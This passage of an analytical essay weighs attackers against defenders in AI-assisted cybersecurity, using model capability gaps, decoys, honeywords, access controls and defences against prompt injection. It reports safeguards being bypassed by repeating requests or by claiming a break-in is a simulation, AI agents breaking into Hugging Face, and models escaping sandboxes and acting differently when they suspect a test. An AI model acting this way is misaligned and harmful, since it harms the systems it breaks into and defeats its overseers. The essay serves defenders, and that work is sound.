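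None of these figures measures detection. Repairing a flaw closes one way into a system, but it doesn't help the defender notice an intruder who uses a stolen credential, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

### How long the head start lasts

An attacker outside the programmes can wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates this wait by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also used a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2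 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The gap on cyber tasks was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In December 2025, AISI used other organisations' data to estimate a gap of 4 to 8 months for AI capabilities in general.

Let g be the time an open model takes to catch up with a closed one, a the time a defender takes to adopt the closed model, and b the time attackers take to adopt the open one. Then

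capability lead = g + b − a.

Attackers can download an open model on the day it appears, so suppose b is zero:

| Time the defender takes to adopt | Lead if open models are 4 months behind | Lead if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | −2 months | 1 month |
| 9 months | −5 months | −2 months |

A defender who takes six months is somewhere between one month ahead of the attackers and two months behind them. With the 2025 gap, the same defender would have been level with the attackers at worst and four months ahead at best.

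Early access lengthens the lead. The first Glasswing members had Mythos Preview about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. If open models take four to seven months after the public release to catch up, a member who took six months to adopt Mythos Preview would have a lead of up to three months. Repairs also use up part of the lead. If a member finds a flaw on the day of a model's public release, and the maintainers publish a fix 90 days later, users have between one and four months to install it before attackers have a comparable open model.

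Open models may take longer to match the biggest recent advances. AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber capability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and doesn't predict when open models will catch up. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

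Attackers benefit from weaker models being cheaper to run. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. The extra attempts help most when the attacker can practise offline.

AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The gap of 4 to 7 months therefore measures only how far open models lag at attacking. Their lag at evading detection could be larger or much smaller.

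### How quickly defenders adopt a new model

Six months is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media in July 2026 that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards of newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attack code. Opus 4.6 was then five months old, and GLM-5.2 was about as good on AISI's short tasks, so Krell no longer had a lead over anyone who could download it, even though stronger models were on sale.

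Regulated organisations can wait even longer for access. On 1 December unwire.hk reported that Mythos 5.2 had become available in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. This was the first place where approved customers could use a Mythos model on material covered by US arms-export rules. Teams that handle such material had waited almost eight months since the start of Glasswing, which is longer than the gap AISI estimated. However, the model they received was much newer.

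A two-day or two-week review hardly matters compared with these delays. Anthropic expects staff time to be the next constraint, because people who know a system still have to confirm each flaw and approve the fix.

### Attackers who do not have to wait

Open-weight models often have safeguards, but these rarely delay an attacker for long. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. Other people publish versions with the safeguards removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July, and that many were still there in November. The count doesn't measure how dangerous these models are, since removing a weak model's safeguards doesn't make it strong.

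Attackers do use capable models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. New Chinese restrictions could lengthen the defenders' lead. The article reports that China's commerce ministry proposed a ban in October on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. It also reports that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba has kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. But nobody can recall the models that are already public, so attackers will keep the abilities they have now.

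An export ban would also leave a state free to use models from its own laboratories. If its unreleased models are three months ahead of its published ones, a gap of 4–7 months shrinks to 1–4 months, which a comparison of public models cannot show.

Some attackers use the same AI suppliers as defenders. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released together in November, are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards immediately has the abilities of Mythos. In August, according to Mediasat, hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies by telling it that a break-in was a simulation. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 had told it a similar story.

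Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor and that its safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are true, most of the earlier blocks were false alarms, and the change helps legitimate users. But the number of blocked requests doesn't show how many harmful ones get through. Attackers who use a hosted model also risk the developer noticing them and closing their accounts.

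A thief who stole a restricted model's weights would avoid that risk and end the defenders' lead the same day. A slower method is distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* reports that the US administration accused Moonshot of stealing American technology for Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at exploits. This would make sense if the original model refused to write them, since the copy would have had no examples to learn from.

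The attacker may also be a model that its developer has not released. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research model at OpenAI, so no access programme could have given Hugging Face an equally strong model. Newer models may attack without authorisation less often. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping from a deliberately weak sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

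### Defenders outside the programmes

Both companies restrict what members can do for others. A security firm needs separate approval from Anthropic to use the unlocked functions for clients, and OpenAI does not let members extend Daybreak to customers, though it has another programme for partners. Many small companies pay an outside firm to watch their networks, so their protection depends on whether a developer approves that firm. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this control over access as a new centre of power in the industry.

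Access has widened somewhat. In August, Anthropic let enterprise-plan customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a security product without joining the verification programme, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Defenders' access to a model can also end without warning. Earlier in the summer, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. A defender who relied on either model for triage would have had to replace it at once, but nobody can withdraw a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

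### Whether open models help defenders more

Open models protect a defender against refusals and suspensions. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter supporting open-weight models. Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM and more than 30 other companies. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* notes that Google and OpenAI supported the letter but did not join the alliance.

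Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* presents both sides of the dispute over open models. Nvidia argues that defenders respond more slowly if they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that his company had never called for a ban on them. But he denied that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Where attackers have a strong natural advantage, he thought openness was at least as likely to help them more, and he wanted rigorous tests before release to settle the question. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

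Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion when it used GLM-5.2, an open model, to reconstruct what had happened, so Help Net Security goes too far in writing that effective defence would have been impossible without an open model. Vetted access to a closed model might have worked as well, and Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's programme. But defenders have to apply for such access before they need it. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is too slow for an attack like this one, in which the agents gained administrator access on the day they broke in. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in November that the properties that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

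Defenders can train an open model on their own telemetry without sending the data to anyone, which is particularly useful for anomaly detection. An attacker can download the same model but not the telemetry. However, the attacker also gets a tool that no developer monitors. Whether an open model helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on how much of an attack it can carry out by itself, so Amodei's proposal to test each model seems better than a general rule. The tests would need active defenders to show whether detection works, and AISI's networks still lacked them.

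### When both sides improve

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender repairs a share s of the flaws he finds before the attacker can use them. The probability that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

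1 − (1 − p(1 − sp))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defender repairs all he finds | He repairs 90% | He repairs 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | Almost 100% |

When both sides have weak models, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. With very strong models, both sides find nearly every flaw, but the defender benefits only if he repairs them. If he repairs just 6%, the share open-source maintainers had repaired by May 2026, better models on both sides would only make the attacker more likely to succeed.

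The example is too pessimistic if the two sides use similar models, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Each of the rest had therefore been found by at least one other model. A defender whose model is similar to the attacker's can repair many of the flaws the attacker would find, provided he searches first.

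Detection has no such later stage in which the defender catches up, because an attacker can always look for another way to behave normally, whereas a program has a limited number of flaws to repair. A better model only brings the defender closer to the total variation bound, but an attacker can use one to lower the bound itself. A defender with a lead of a few months would therefore probably gain more by repairing flaws than by building a detector that works only while the lead lasts.

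## Defences that do not need the better model

Fixing a flaw closes one of the attacker's routes, whichever side has the stronger model. Some other defences work even if the defender has no lead, because they use something that skill alone doesn't give an attacker, such as a secret, control of the network or a view of other victims. A capable attacker can still weaken most of these advantages.

### Decoys

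A decoy can be a false machine, credential or file. Only the defender knows which items are false, so anyone who touches one has probably been searching where they shouldn't, and the defender needs no baseline to interpret the alert. Suppose staff touch a decoy by accident once in 100 days on a network with a million events a day. The false-positive rate is then 1 in 100 million, a thousand times lower than the rate that made half the alerts true in the first example of the base-rate problem.

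Suppose an intruder finds 100 credentials, 90 real ones and 10 decoys, and tries 10 of them at random. The probability that he touches no decoy is

(90/100) · (89/99) · … · (81/91) ≈ 0.33,

so the decoys expose him with a probability of about 0.67. If he recognises and avoids 8 of the decoys, only 2 remain among 92 credentials, and the probability falls to about 0.21.

An intruder who needs only one working credential runs a smaller risk. For a single random choice, Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give the probability of detection as

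k / (m + k) · (1 − β),

where m is the number of real credentials, k the number of decoys and β the chance that the detector misses a decoy. With 90 real credentials, 10 decoys and a detector that misses nothing, this is 10%. To raise it to two-thirds, the defender would need 180 decoys.

Access keys are easy to fake because they are usually random strings. If the defender uses the same generator for decoys and real keys, both have the same distribution, and no model can tell them apart from the strings alone. Their surroundings are harder to fake, since a real key may appear in the settings of a working program and have a recent date of last use. Chauhan and Revankar warn that the factor k/(m + k) can collapse if the attacker can use such cues to tell which key a tool really uses.

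### Honeywords

Passwords are harder to fake because people choose them. In 2013 Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed storing k passwords for each account, one real and the rest decoys called honeywords. A separate machine records which one is real. If a thief steals and cracks the password file, then logs in with a honeyword, that machine raises an alarm.

Juels and Rivest measured how well honeywords blend in by their flatness, the highest probability that any attacker can pick the real password on the first guess. With k candidates, perfect honeywords have a flatness of 1/k, or 5% for 20 candidates. *When AI Defeats Password Deception!* (2024) describes a neural network built to pick out the real password and evaluates it on lists of 20 candidates for each of 500 users. But a test with one network can't show how well a better one would do.

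Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword*, therefore calculated the flatness for an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows both the distribution P of human passwords and the distribution Q of the honeywords the defender uses to imitate them. The attacker's best guess is the candidate with the highest ratio P/Q. If an account has two candidates, and one is three times as likely under P as under Q while the other is equally likely under both, the first has a 75% chance of being the real password.

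Su and colleagues proved that

1/k + TV(P, Q)/k ≤ flatness ≤ 1/k + TV(P, Q).

With 20 candidates and a total variation distance of 0.1, the flatness is between 5.5% and 15%. Even the best possible attacker's first guess is wrong at least 85% of the time, so a new model cannot change this result. To reduce the distance to 0.1 in the experiments, the defender typically needed a training set about ten times the size of the password distribution, often tens of millions of passwords.

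A site cannot announce a breach at the first honeyword login, because honeywords resemble common passwords and people who have stolen nothing will sometimes guess one. Su and colleagues mention 10,000 honeyword logins as a possible threshold for the whole site. A thief who makes one guess per account can enter about 1,800 accounts before reaching that threshold if the flatness is 15%, or about 530 if the honeywords are perfect. He can enter more by starting with the accounts where he is surest which password is real.

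The proof also assumes that the thief knows nothing about individual users. If a user reused a password that has leaked from another site, the thief can look for it among the candidates and ignore the rest.

### Whether language models recognise decoys

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on humans. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the human testers took the bait about 37% of the time. The study used questionnaires, so it measured the models' stated choices rather than their behaviour during an attack.

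Models recognise decoys much more often when told what to look for. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, gave an attacking agent a list of known signs of decoy machines. The share of decoys it identified correctly rose from 19% to 97%, and it mistook the real service for a decoy 0.7% of the time. Without the list, the agent had come across the signs about as often but had not linked them to decoys.

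If an intruder recognised false credentials at the same rates, the ten decoys in the example would expose him about 59% of the time without such a list and 3% of the time with it. But the decoys in this experiment were open-source programs whose peculiarities other researchers had already published. A defender can avoid many of these peculiarities by using an ordinary machine, not used for real work, as a decoy.

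Some decoys exploit weaknesses of present models, such as the biases, limited memory and ways of splitting text into tokens that Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky use in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Others contain hidden instructions for the attacking agent, and *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist these. Both kinds may stop working when the attacker gets a better model, but a false key still works as long as they can't tell it from a real one.

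A decoy also has to be somewhere the attacker will look. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small language model access to a web service that leaked a real key on a page meant for developers. The model found the key, copied the protected records in six requests and never touched the decoys placed elsewhere. Ghifiardi then tested a smaller model on three versions of the service, with 20 sessions for each:

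| Version | Sessions in which records were stolen | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Page removed | 0 | 0 |
| Page offers a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The decoy added no protection in this test, but it identified the attacker, which an error page could not do. The model's instructions included the page's location, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker would find a decoy unaided.

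In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key fetched the page, used the decoy key instead and lost its access. Decoys have a low false-positive rate only if legitimate users leave them alone, and AI agents may do so less reliably than people. If each of a company's 1,000 agents uses a decoy once a year, the company will get about three false alerts a day.

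### Sending attackers to a copy

Decoys can help protect an application whose flaws nobody has repaired yet. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read an application's source code, list the parts most likely to have flaws, and plan false pages and credentials. When a visitor touches a decoy or sends a known attack pattern to a listed part, a simple program redirects all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that contains false secrets.

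Roh and colleagues tested this against Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack system that ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker | Applications attacked | Compromised without a defence | Compromised with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, new applications | 20 | 15 | 0 |

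The result for Opus 4.8 is the most relevant to a defender whose model is no better than the attacker's, because the same model planned the defence and carried out the attack. But Roh and colleagues had developed the defence on these 40 applications with this attacker in mind. Against ARTEX, the defender probably had the stronger model.

The defender did not have to find the flaw first. In the first set of ARTEX tests, the defender's list included the part with the flaw in only 22 of 39 plans, yet ARTEX never compromised the real application when the list left that part out. It probed so widely that it was detected before it found the flaw. Decoys or false pages exposed it in 23 of the 51 valid runs, and attack patterns exposed it in the other 28. A better attacker could need fewer probes, and this defence would not stop an attacker whose first suspicious request succeeds.

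ARTEX reported a false secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, some of which tested a more elaborate version of the defence. In five of those reports, it called something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a false secret in 80 runs, so it may be harder to deceive. The defence still kept it out of most of the real applications, because moving an attacker to a copy works even if the attacker doesn't believe what it finds there.

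*AgentSnare* (2026) argues that fixed decoys become less effective as an advanced agent explores, so it adds decoys during the attack. Roh and colleagues also tried this, but found no significant improvement over the fixed plan. They did not compare either version with simply blocking the attacker. Their program also had an easier task than it would on the internet, because each attacker kept the same connection throughout. If an attacker returned under a new identity, the program would treat it as an unknown visitor.

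### Control over what counts as normal

The defender decides what people and programs on the network may do. Under least privilege, each account has only the permissions its work requires. An allowlist names the programs a machine may run or the addresses it may contact, and the machine blocks all others. These restrictions stop some attacks outright, as they did at Hugging Face. They also help an anomaly detector, because they leave less normal activity for an intruder to hide among.

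In the earlier example, opening payroll files made up 1% of the accountant's actions and 11% of the actions of the intruder using her account. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the best detector could catch only 0.11% of the intruder's actions. If a payroll clerk takes over this work and the accountant loses access to the files, she might still click on one by mistake once in 100,000 actions. If the defender raises an alert at every attempt to open a payroll file, and the intruder behaves as before, the detection rate rises to 11% and the false-positive rate falls to 0.001%.

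A careful intruder whose account lacked permission to open payroll files would check its permissions and not try, but he still wouldn't get the files. He would have to take over the account of a payroll clerk, who normally opens them. Least privilege therefore reduces the number of accounts that are useful to him, and the defender can watch those few more closely.

Allowlists have the same effect on outgoing traffic. If the Hugging Face servers that process datasets could contact only the company's own storage, each attempt to reach a text-sharing site would fail and produce a clear alert. Commands hidden in uploaded datasets would still get through.

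Restrictions also make simple detection rules more useful. Elastic, which sells such rules, advises defenders to look for four outcomes of an attack: a server process that starts a command shell or download tool, the collection of credentials, the use of those credentials, and a new program that contacts an unusual address. It recommends keeping the rules active even for approved AI agents. The rate of false alerts will depend on how often legitimate programs on the network do the same things, so it should be low where the defender has forbidden them.

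A limit on volume works even if the detector misses the attack. Suppose the account from the earlier example, which normally sends out 100 megabytes a day, is limited to 200. Normal traffic leaves an intruder 100 megabytes a day, so he needs at least 20 days to copy the 2,000-megabyte database. With 1,000 such accounts, however, he could finish in about half an hour. The defender should therefore also limit the database. If it releases at most 100 megabytes a day beyond its normal traffic, the theft takes 20 days however many accounts the intruder controls.

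This limit applies even to an intruder who doesn't mind being discovered, unlike the square-root law, which limits only what an intruder can take undetected. It gives the defender time to respond, but not if the target is as small as a signing key. It also hinders staff who occasionally have to move a large file, and an intruder can exploit any exception made for them.

### Logs the attacker cannot rewrite

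An intruder who controls a machine can usually edit the logs on it. The defender can make later changes visible with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code and makes it practically impossible to find another text with the same code. If H is the hash function and eₙ the nth log entry, the system calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

Each code depends on all the entries before it, so an intruder who alters entry 500 has to recalculate every later code. Ghifiardi used such a chain and points out that someone who can replace the whole record can recalculate those codes. If the system sends the latest code to a separate machine every minute, the intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of entries without creating a mismatch with the codes stored there.

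The chain shows that nobody changed an entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true. An intruder who controls the program that writes the log can record false events from then on, or stop recording. The defender can detect some of these false or missing entries by comparing the log with records from other machines, such as the file server that carried out a command.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the attacker's skill

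Cryptographic authentication gives a particularly strong guarantee. Two machines that share a secret key can attach a 128-bit code to each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. An attacker who sends a billion random guesses a second for a year has about one chance in 10²² of getting one accepted. A better model would improve the attacker's chances only if it found a flaw in the method or a way to get the key.

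In Ghifiardi's system, the component that cuts off attackers accepts an alert only if it carries a valid code, is no more than 30 seconds old and has not arrived before. In tests it rejected a false alert and a repeated genuine one. Without such checks, an attacker could cut off legitimate users by sending alerts that name them.

Authentication proves that the sender had the key, not that they were entitled to it, so it would not have stopped the agents that found a signing key at Hugging Face. An attacker can also take over a session after its owner has logged in, or persuade an employee to approve a request. An anomaly detector may still detect unusual use of that access.

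Software can also be written in a memory-safe language, which guarantees that it won't read or write outside the memory set aside for it. This removes a large class of flaws that attackers use to run their own code. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the specification describes what people want.

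Neither guarantee covers a program that does something dangerous by design. According to Elastic, the agents gained control at Hugging Face through template injection, in which a program treats part of an uploaded file as code and runs it. A program written in a memory-safe language can still do this, and so can a verified program unless its specification rules it out.

AI agents that read untrusted text need a different guarantee, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates instructions from data outside the language model. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. An email can supply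 a name or a date but cannot add a step to the plan.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a similar separation. The system gives each input a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions have the highest level, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything the system derives from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels. A small program outside the model allows an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough.

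Shkolnikov checked these rules for 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which untrusted text could authorise an action or change the task. A further proof extends the result to longer chains of inputs. The result holds for any language model, including one that a dishonest supplier has trained to help attackers. But the operator, the program that assigns the levels and the program that enforces the rules must all be trustworthy.

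The guarantee doesn't cover what the model writes. To protect the text as well, Shkolnikov had the model strip commands from untrusted inputs before using them. With Google's Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of hidden instructions that failed to influence the answer from 27% to 94%, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers from 77% to 73%. The share was 87% when another model adapted its attacks to the defence. One hidden instruction made the model answer with a haiku when the operator had asked for a summary. None of the adaptive attacks authorised an action.

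False information can still affect an action that the operator has approved. Suppose the operator tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The rules stop text in the invoice from starting another action, but the agent may still send the money to a false account number unless the system requires that number to come from a trusted source. A detector that compares the number with earlier payments could catch the false one.

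The same rules cause a problem for language models that triage alerts. An alert often contains text the attacker wrote, so a verdict based on it would have low trust and could not authorise closing the alert. This would stop the false explanations that deceived the models in Canale's tests. But analysts would have to read all of these alerts, including the false alarms the model was meant to remove. The model could safely close only alerts that trusted records explain by themselves.

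### What several victims can see together

A signal too weak for one organisation to notice may be obvious when many organisations combine their data. Suppose an internet address normally sends 25 requests a day to each of 30 companies, with a standard deviation of 5, and an attacker using it adds 5 requests at each. Each company sees an increase of one standard deviation, and if the counts follow a normal distribution, 16% of harmless addresses show at least that much on any day. Together the companies expect 750 requests with a standard deviation of about 27, so the extra 150 put the total 5.5 standard deviations above normal. Even if they check a million addresses every day, they will see a harmless one reach that level only about once in seven weeks.

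The earlier argument about repeated observations also applies to observing many victims at once, instead of one victim over a long time. Combining observations across victims helps a defender detect an attacker who spreads a campaign thinly, as copies of an AI agent easily could. Anthropic was able to observe the GTG-1002 campaign across victims in this way.

But an attacker who uses a different address, account and method at each company leaves no obvious evidence to combine across them, and a stronger model makes it easier to vary all three. He can also attack only one company. The example also assumes that harmless changes at different companies are independent, but a software update can make thousands of machines contact the same new address on the same day. Someone has to recognise such common causes, or the combined detector will keep raising false alerts.

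Sharing also raises practical problems, since logs contain personal data and business secrets. Companies can avoid some of these problems by sharing only hashes of stolen credentials or suspicious files. Hugging Face and OpenAI might have connected their incidents sooner this way, because both had copies of the same stolen credentials.

Combining signals also helps within one company. Elastic recreated the Hugging Face intrusion with artificial data and reports that its language-model tool assembled the scattered alerts into a single account of the attack. The attack was already known, and Elastic gave no false-positive rate, so the demonstration does not show how often the tool connects unrelated alerts.

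### Containing the damage

A late alert does less harm if the defender can act on it immediately. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login page to a program that cuts off whoever uses it. In one test, the attacker had a valid key but lost access to the protected records within 303 milliseconds of starting to log in. A legitimate client on the same system completed all 100 of its requests. An agent that opens ten files a second could open three in 303 milliseconds, compared with about 1.2 million in the 33 hours between the takeover of Hugging Face's clusters and the start of work on Monday.

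The 303 milliseconds start when the attacker uses the decoy, not at the break-in. In a test with several attacking agents, three used a decoy key between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it, and each then lost its access. Two others never used a decoy key and kept their access. An attacker with many identities can therefore lose some of them and continue the attack.

An automatic response should be easy to reverse, because some alerts will be false. Ghifiardi's system blocks a client for 15 minutes. Ten false alerts a day would block legitimate clients for two and a half hours in total, which many companies would accept. They would want stronger evidence before blocking a client permanently or shutting down a whole service. A defender can therefore use a lower alert threshold for mild responses than for severe ones.

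Someone must have the authority to order severe responses. The post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident that Rob T. Lee described for SANS recommends giving someone this authority in advance and naming a person responsible for each AI agent. The authority would not have helped on the Saturday of the break-in unless an alert had also woken the person who held it.

A defender who moves an attacker to a copy of the application contains him without revealing that he has been noticed, so he learns less from the failure. In the tests on new applications, ARTEX typically went on attacking for about 25 minutes after the switch, until its time ran out. If the copy was properly isolated, the defender could study ARTEX's methods during that time without further risk to the real application.

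The defender can also limit in advance the harm a successful intruder can do. Credentials that expire after an hour are of little use to someone who steals them and leaves, though an intruder who stays on the machine can collect new ones. Backups that no ordinary account can delete let the company restore systems that an intruder destroys, but they can't make stolen data secret again.

Most of these defences leave a gap that anomaly detection can partly fill:

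| Defence | Advantage it uses | What removes the advantage | What anomaly detection adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Secret knowledge of which items are false | Cues that reveal the decoys, or an attacker who needs only one credential | Can catch the misuse of a real credential |
| Honeywords | Secret knowledge of the real password, and data on how people choose passwords | A leak of the same password elsewhere | Can catch an unusual login with the right password |
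| Moving attackers to a copy | Knowledge of the application and control of access to it | An attack that succeeds at once, or a change of identity | Can identify suspicious visitors who avoid the decoys |
| Least privilege and allowlists | Control of what is permitted | Too many exceptions, or theft of an account with the right permissions | Can catch unusual use of permitted actions |
| Volume limits | Control of how fast data can leave | A target small enough to fit within the limit | Can catch slow copying below the limit |
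| Protected logs | Control of a separate machine | False entries written at the source | Can find gaps and contradictions in the records |
| Cryptographic authentication | A secret key | Theft of the key, or a persuaded employee | Can catch a valid key in an unusual place |
| Memory-safe or verified software | Proof that certain flaws are absent | A flaw that the proof does not cover | Can catch a program doing something new |
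| Rules that stop untrusted text from authorising actions | Fixed rules outside the model | Wrong trust levels, or false data in an approved action | Can catch an unusual amount or recipient |
| Pooled detection | A view of many victims | Different identities and methods for each victim, or a single target | Supplies the weak signals to combine |
| Containment and recovery | Power to cut off access and restore systems | Theft that is complete before the alert | Can raise the alert that starts the response |
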